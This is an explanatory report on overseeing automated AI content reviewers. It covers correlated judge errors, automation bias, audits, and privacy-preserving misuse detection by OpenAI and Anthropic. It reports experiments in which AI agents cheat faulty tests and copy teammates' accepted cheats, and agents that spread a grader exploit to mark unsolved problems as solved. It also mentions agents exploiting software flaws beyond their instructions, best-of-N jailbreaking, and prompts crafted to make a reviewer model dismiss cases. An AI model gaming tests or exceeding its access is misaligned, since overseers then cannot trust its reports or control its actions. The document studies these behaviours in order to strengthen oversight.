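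Using another company's model to check an automated reviewer has limited benefit because the two models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. This problem may get worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

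Using a different type of AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models were often wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

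Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. On one benchmark, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models raised that to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was slightly more accurate, at 93.3 percent against 91.5. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which mistakes the judges share. For a chatbot company, the planted cases and the dismissals that people have already checked could serve as that set.

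The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check whether another agent had completed a task, then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In most cases where the note misled the two Claude judges, they had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to it. Notes credited to an earlier AI judge had less influence than those credited to an expert, but their influence was still substantial.

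### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A shared record can spread bad habits as well as verdicts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the faulty test or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass it.

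In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, labeled accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94 percent among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4 percent among those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

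Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming, so automated reviewers may behave differently. But cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it had spread through their shared library, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

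If one automated reviewer finds that closing a case as fiction always passes the company's automatic checks, and the case is saved in a folder of examples for other reviewers, they might start closing cases the same way. A company should therefore keep its reviewers from reading each other's decisions. If an audit finds a bad decision, the company should remove it from any shared examples instead of just marking it as wrong.

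### People who trust the machine too much

The 285 cases that reach people each day usually come with a label and perhaps a summary. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on such output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when an employee approves a ban because the model misread a joke. In errors of omission, they miss a problem that the system didn't point out, such as a threat that the summary left out.

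Wrong suggestions from an AI system can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

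Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. Doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent. About 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

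Citing evidence for an answer helps people when the answer is right but misleads them when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions before and after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source supporting the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did support it.

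These numbers are small, but they matter for summaries that cite a message number for each claim. An employee may see that message 216 exists and mentions a gun, and accept the model's conclusion without checking whether the message supports it. People who oversee AI agents can make a similar mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. They missed hidden defects but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

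Other studies find weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on computer-assisted pathology, automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result.

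A content reviewer with a high quota may be more like those online workers than like a pathologist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. A company can make disagreement relatively easier by requiring the same number of clicks and the same short explanation for approving a recommendation as for rejecting it.

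The company can also hide the model's label until the employee has read the messages and recorded her own judgment. *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This takes longer, but with 285 cases a day instead of 10,095, the company has time for it, at least for bans and referrals to the police.

### Whether human oversight works at all

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. Some of the policies require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that people can overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green argues that none of this reliably helps. People often overrule an algorithm when it is right, explanations can make them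 trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green also objects that oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable. An agency can use an unreliable algorithm because a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes requiring agencies to first justify using the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval.

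Green himself mentions some contrary evidence from a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that current ideas about oversight rest on problematic assumptions but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial tasks, so researchers know little about how people oversee AI at work.

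More recent evidence supports Green on discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

A chatbot company can easily produce the evidence Green demands by testing its own overseers. Suppose it adds 40 deliberately wrong ban recommendations, using invented accounts, to the employees' queue over a month. If the employees reject 36, their approval is a real safeguard, but if they reject only 10, the company shouldn't tell users or regulators that a person decides every ban. In that case, it could lower the quota or hide the model's label, then repeat the test.

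### Outside auditors

A company that audits itself decides what counts as serious, which dismissals to sample and whether each one was a mistake. At every step, it has an incentive to keep the number of mistakes low. An outside auditor should therefore draw the sample from the complete log and have its own readers judge the cases before they learn what the company decided.

This means that strangers from another organization read private conversations, most of them harmless. The auditor can reduce how many they read by starting with its own planted cases. These contain no user data, and the company can't prepare its reviewer for them if it hasn't seen them. The auditor could then read a smaller sample of real dismissals on the company's premises, under the same access limits as the staff.

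An outside auditor may also not know things that the company's staff know, such as what a new slang term means or which threats are part of a popular game. The auditor should therefore let the company dispute individual findings, and should publish how many it changed as a result.

### Who answers for a mistake

If an audit finds that the automated reviewer dismissed a real threat, no employee made that decision, but someone still has to answer for it. That should be a person who could have prevented the mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, which creates only an illusion of control.

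They divide oversight into layers. At the chatbot company, the employee who approves a ban could be responsible for that ban, provided she had the time and the messages she needed. The manager of violence review would be responsible for the automated reviewer's error rate, including cases it wrongly dismisses, because he can change its instructions or take it out of service. A compliance officer outside his team would be responsible for making sure that the audits take place and that someone acts on them.

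If an executive requires each employee to handle 300 cases a day, and an employee then approves a wrongful ban in under two minutes, the executive should answer for much of the mistake. The law may not assign responsibility this way. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls mainly on AI suppliers, and so doesn't adequately address causes such as working conditions.

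The manager should also commit in advance to a limit on errors. For example, he might decide that if the reviewer dismisses more than 15 percent of the planted threats in any month, employees will read all flags about violence until he has fixed the reviewer. Otherwise, he would have to decide whether missing 18 percent is acceptable while knowing that he would need to find 200 people to replace the reviewer if he switched it off.

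## Automated review without access by the provider's staff

Somebody has to read private conversations to check what an automated reviewer dismisses, and many business customers don't want that person to work for their AI provider. Some hospitals, banks and law firms have zero data retention, so the provider keeps no text for its employees to read. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a system in which software looks for misuse and the provider's employees can't see the text.

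### Why Anthropic began keeping prompts for 30 days

Since June 9, customers with zero data retention have had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and responses for 30 days to use the models listed in its *Covered Models*. By November, the list contained versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The terms for older models stayed the same. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

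Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to misuse that is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the same problem with the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A student could ask any of these questions, but together they look like preparation for an attack.

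Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But once the text of a conversation is gone, automated review can't reassess a harmless-looking question in light of a later one.

Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. Some strictly limit who may see privileged legal material, inside information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are trained and cleared to handle it. If another company stores their data, they may also have to notify all their own customers and change their contracts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, as it would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests on the model.

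Stored text can also end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court ordered the company to keep logs that were due for deletion, including some that users had already erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. A promise not to look at the data would not have given those customers the same protection.

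In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. In September, it offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models until a replacement was ready. Its classifiers still check each of those customers' requests in real time, but Anthropic has no stored month of text to search for patterns. Although it may have judged that a selected group of customers posed little risk for a few months, the exception suggests that calling the rule essential was an overstatement.

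### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose a thief steals the credentials that a hospital's software uses to connect to an OpenAI model. Over a week, he uses the hospital's account to ask Houze's questions. OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention examine each request separately and detect nothing.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19 to detect misuse. The prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with a key that the customer controls and can withdraw. OpenAI's employees have no copy of that key. In both versions, automated systems read related requests together.

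If the automated reviewers detect a threat, the hospital receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only a safety signal with a category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high," which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The hospital investigates using its own records and may discover the theft. If OpenAI has already acted against the account, the hospital can appeal and choose which prompts to share.

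The rule that employees never see the content has one exception. US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible examples, and people review them. This applies even to customers with zero data retention. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs could trigger the exception by accident, and an OpenAI employee would see a patient's picture. The patient would lose privacy, but the employee may also prevent a false report about the hospital.

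OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It doesn't appear to have announced either by early December.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what a bank would need. Their questions included "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look," according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

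The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer can hold the data. If the hospital used Claude under this system, its prompts and responses would go to its own cloud storage, with its own encryption key, access rules and audit logging. Anthropic's software would analyze a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the software looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.

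When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The hospital's security team collects the case from the hospital's storage or through an API, and can import it into the software the team already uses to track security alerts. The team then opens the original prompts itself. A case may also concern an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

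Anthropic opened a public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's own managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. Customers of those services have to trust Amazon's or Google's software and staff instead of Anthropic's.

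Several details could surprise a customer:

- Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A hospital that only moved its data into its own storage would presumably still allow Anthropic's employees to review flags.
- Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills the hospital for storing the data and for each time a program reads it.
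- Some features stop working. For example, the hospital could no longer submit large batches of requests for later processing.
- Other features keep working but fall outside the arrangement. If the hospital uploaded a chart through the Files API, Anthropic would store the file under its usual terms, and no error message would warn the hospital.

That last point comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which also warns that Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years "even with ZDR" (zero data retention). It doesn't explain how this fits with a system in which Anthropic is supposed to keep no copy. A hospital should have this clarified in its contract before relying on the stronger promise.

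### What the companies have not explained

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the basic objection to both systems that a promise to keep employees from seeing the data doesn't cover the provider's software. The software has to decrypt and read a prompt to scan it, regardless of who owns the storage or the key. The hospital can stop future reading by withdrawing its key, but until then it has to trust the software.

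When that comparison appeared, neither company had published the criteria its system uses to decide what is unsafe or an independent audit of its design, and their announcements give no error rates. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* links to a technical white paper, but it covers the June rule, under which Anthropic stores the data and approved employees can read flagged conversations. It also isn't clear whether a court could order an AI company to hand over logs that sit on its customers' servers.

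It is also unclear what Anthropic learns from a Safety Case. Its announcement says that flags go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a signal to Anthropic. If there is none, a customer planning an attack would be the only one to receive the warning. Anthropic could still catch that customer through its checks on single requests, but it considered those checks inadequate in June. OpenAI at least learns from the category and severity that something is wrong.

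Because the customer controls the storage, an employee who misuses Claude and also administers the hospital's cloud account might be able to delete the evidence. The hospital should assign different administrators to the storage and the AI tools, and keep the log of deletions where neither administrator can change it.

### Proving which program read the data

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or moving between computers. A program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and a server administrator could normally then copy it from memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by having the processor set aside a protected area of memory, often called an enclave, that the operating system and the server's administrators cannot read.

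The hospital still needs to know which program is running in the enclave. It can find out through remote attestation, which typically works like this:

1. As the program loads, the processor calculates a hash of its code. The hash can also cover the detection model and its settings.
2. The hospital sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old result.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that it can trace to its manufacturer.
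4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program that it, or an auditor it trusts, has examined.
5. If they match, the hospital's key system sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the enclave.

If an employee of the provider added code that saved a copy of every prompt, the hash would change and the hospital's system would refuse to release the key. This is much stronger protection than a written policy, which the employee could ignore. Attestation would also give an auditor reliable evidence of the reviewer's exact version, one of the most important fields in a review log.

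Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds such infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The talk describes the field as still being explored. Neither company's announcement mentions enclaves or attestation, so customers can't assume that either system uses them.

The guarantee is also limited to the program that runs in the enclave. The model that answers a prompt has to read it too, so if only the safety review runs in an enclave, the answering model may still hold the prompt in ordinary memory on another server. The hospital would need attestation for every program that handles the prompt, including the one that passes it along. The hospital also has to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves, especially with physical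 access to the machine.

### Why attestation can't vouch for a judgment

Suppose the hospital's laboratory asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium so it can test a patient's sample. The detector labels the request "biological weapons, high." Attestation proves that an unmodified copy of the approved detector produced this label. It doesn't show whether the label is right or how often the detector makes this mistake. Somebody has to test the detector on cases with known answers to find that out.

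The enclave's hash confirms which program ran, but it can't guarantee how a language model will behave. An auditor can learn nearly everything about a simple filter by reading its code, whereas a language model's behavior also depends on the text it receives. An attacker could write a prompt that makes the model close the case, and the hash would stay the same because the approved program still ran. If the model can write free text, it could also include a patient's name in its output. The enclave stops employees from looking inside, but only strict limits on the output can control what the model discloses.

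Tetali also mentions the difficulty of handling updates. A provider may need to change its detector within hours of discovering a new attack, and every change produces a new hash. If the hospital insists on examining each version first, it will run an outdated detector for days. If it automatically accepts any version the provider has signed, it must trust the provider again. A reasonable compromise would be to accept signed updates immediately but record every hash in a public tamper-evident log. An auditor could examine the code later, and the provider couldn't deny having used it.

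Incidents and appeals are even harder to handle. When an ordinary detector suddenly flags thousands of innocent requests, engineers read some of them to find the cause. If the detector runs in an enclave, they can see that the number of flags has jumped, but they can't read the flagged requests unless a customer shares them.

### Reading conversations to describe groups

Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, keeps employees from reading conversations by releasing only findings about groups. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as "What task is the user working on?" Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions for each one. The system groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The system then drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The screenwriter's pages might add one to the count for "writing violent scenes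 for a film" without any employee seeing them.

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic used the system to give outside researchers data on how people use Claude. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations, all from consumer plans. The teams never had access to the conversations themselves.

Anthropic then asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results, giving them two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. They identified no users, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. This didn't reveal who had used the software, but Anthropic plans to require many more users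 per group in future studies.

This is encouraging, but the test covered only attackers outside the company, working from what Anthropic published. The threat model, Anthropic's written list of the attacks it considers, excludes its own internal use of the system. The test therefore offers no evidence about an employee with access to unpublished results. Anthropic's staff also read every group description before releasing it, a safeguard that a faster system might omit. For the three teams, they removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups. Some of those edits hid ways around Anthropic's safeguards, so the figures don't measure privacy leaks.

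Annamalai and colleagues' attack on Clio, described earlier, used planted chats to draw out a target's information. Anthropic considers this impractical against its research program because the attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates or the researchers' questions in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled and then get past review. This argument is good when applied to an occasional study, but it would be weaker for a safety system that reads all traffic every day. The attacker wouldn't have to guess when to plant the chats, though he would still need some way to see the results.

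The descriptions can also be wrong. The system's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behavior clearly, and it sometimes makes conversations sound more harmful than they are. An employee who reads "users seeking to hurt a relative" can't open the chats to check whether most are from people writing fiction. Anthropic also warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will report one even where there is none, and recommends letting the model answer "nothing notable." The same advice applies to any automated reviewer whose summaries replace the original text.

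Group findings can't justify banning a particular user or calling the police, because the descriptions don't identify anyone. A company that wants to act on an individual account still has to examine that account's conversations in some other way.

### The hospital as investigator

Both enterprise systems protect the hospital against a curious employee at the AI provider. An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't look up a former partner's medical chart, because he would have no chart to open. But investigations still have to happen. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said of OpenAI's system that zero data retention has moved the burden of investigating to the customer without removing it.

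If the hospital received 12 alerts a week and spent 45 minutes on each, it would have nine hours of extra work every week. A large bank's security team could easily absorb this, but it would burden a clinic with one computer technician. The technician would also lack the experience of the provider's staff, who review flags from thousands of customers and may immediately recognize an attack that the technician may never have seen.

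The hospital also has advantages. It knows that its laboratory tests dangerous bacteria, and it can call the person who sent the request. In many cases, it could settle in five minutes what an outsider would have to guess from the text. Regulated customers asked for their own staff to do this work, so they evidently think it is worth the drawbacks.

This arrangement is weak against attacks that span several customers. If a thief spreads his questions across accounts stolen from three companies, each company will hold only a third of the evidence. Anthropic gave the need to connect data across accounts as a reason for retaining that data. Neither announcement states whether the new systems can compare the contents of different customers' storage, and many customers would object to such comparisons.

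### Correcting a wrong flag

After the laboratory's request, OpenAI would know only that the hospital's account had produced a signal such as "biological weapons, high." An employee who could read the request would probably clear it within a minute. Without access to the text, OpenAI can restrict the account because of the label, ignore the label, or ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital may have to disclose the text it wanted to keep private to prove that it did nothing wrong.

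Some customers will refuse to share their data. Suppose OpenAI's detector produces 1,000 severe signals in a month, and customers share enough to show that 100 were mistakes. OpenAI can't tell how many of the other 900 were correct, and how many came from customers who chose to stop using a feature or accept a restriction rather than share data. It therefore can't measure the detector's error rate well, and it gets few examples for improving the detector.

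Wrongly dismissed cases are even harder to find, because the provider's employees can't sample them and the customer receives alerts only about cases that the detector didn't dismiss. The provider can still test its detector with invented attacks. With the provider's agreement, a customer could stage a harmless imitation of an attack and check whether an alert arrives. The customer could also read a small sample of its own unflagged traffic, if it accepts the loss of privacy for its staff and patients.

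Customers could help without sharing any text by returning a code for each alert, such as "real attack," "authorized security test" or "laboratory work." If customers labeled 80 percent of the biology alerts as laboratory work, the provider would know that the detector needed adjusting. The provider couldn't fully trust the codes, since a guilty customer would choose an innocent one, but this would matter little for improving the detector as long as most customers were honest.

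### The nurse on the night shift

A nurse might use her hospital's chatbot to ask about her own depression. Under the old form of zero data retention, the provider kept nothing, and the hospital may not have kept anything either. To use the newest Claude models under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the hospital must store 30 days of conversations. An analyst at Anthropic can't read what she wrote, but someone at the hospital might be able to. For many employees that would be worse, because their manager has more power over their careers than a stranger does.

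Neither company's announcement requires the customer to tell her about an alert or about who opened her conversation while investigating it. The customer controls the access log and decides who may see it. If she lived in Spain, she could ask the hospital when and why anyone read the conversation, as J.M. asked his bank. In the United States, HIPAA doesn't generally give employees that right.

The hospital could place much the same limits on its own security team as it would want the provider to place on its reviewers. An alert would let the team open only the requests it refers to, a second person would have to approve any wider search, and the log would record both. The hospital could also tell staff, before they use the chatbot, that the hospital stores their conversations and for how long. The customer controls these measures, so a provider could make them a condition of using the system.

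### Why consumers are left out

The screenwriter can't use either system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans, from the free version to Pro. Anthropic's documentation also excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Employees may therefore still read flagged conversations from the people most likely to tell a chatbot about their marriage or their illness.

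Part of the reason is practical. A hospital has cloud storage, encryption keys and staff who can investigate an alert, but the screenwriter has none of these. If she were planning a real attack, sending her the alert would only warn her that the company had noticed.

Some of the technology could still protect the screenwriter. A provider could run its automated reviewer in an enclave and release only a label for nearly all flagged consumer chats. For the few that might lead to a ban or a call to the police, it would need to let a person read the relevant messages first. The enclave's program could require two employees to approve the release and could write a log entry before releasing any text. The provider could then prove that nobody had read her pages after the automated reviewer dismissed them, as long as no other copy existed outside the enclave.
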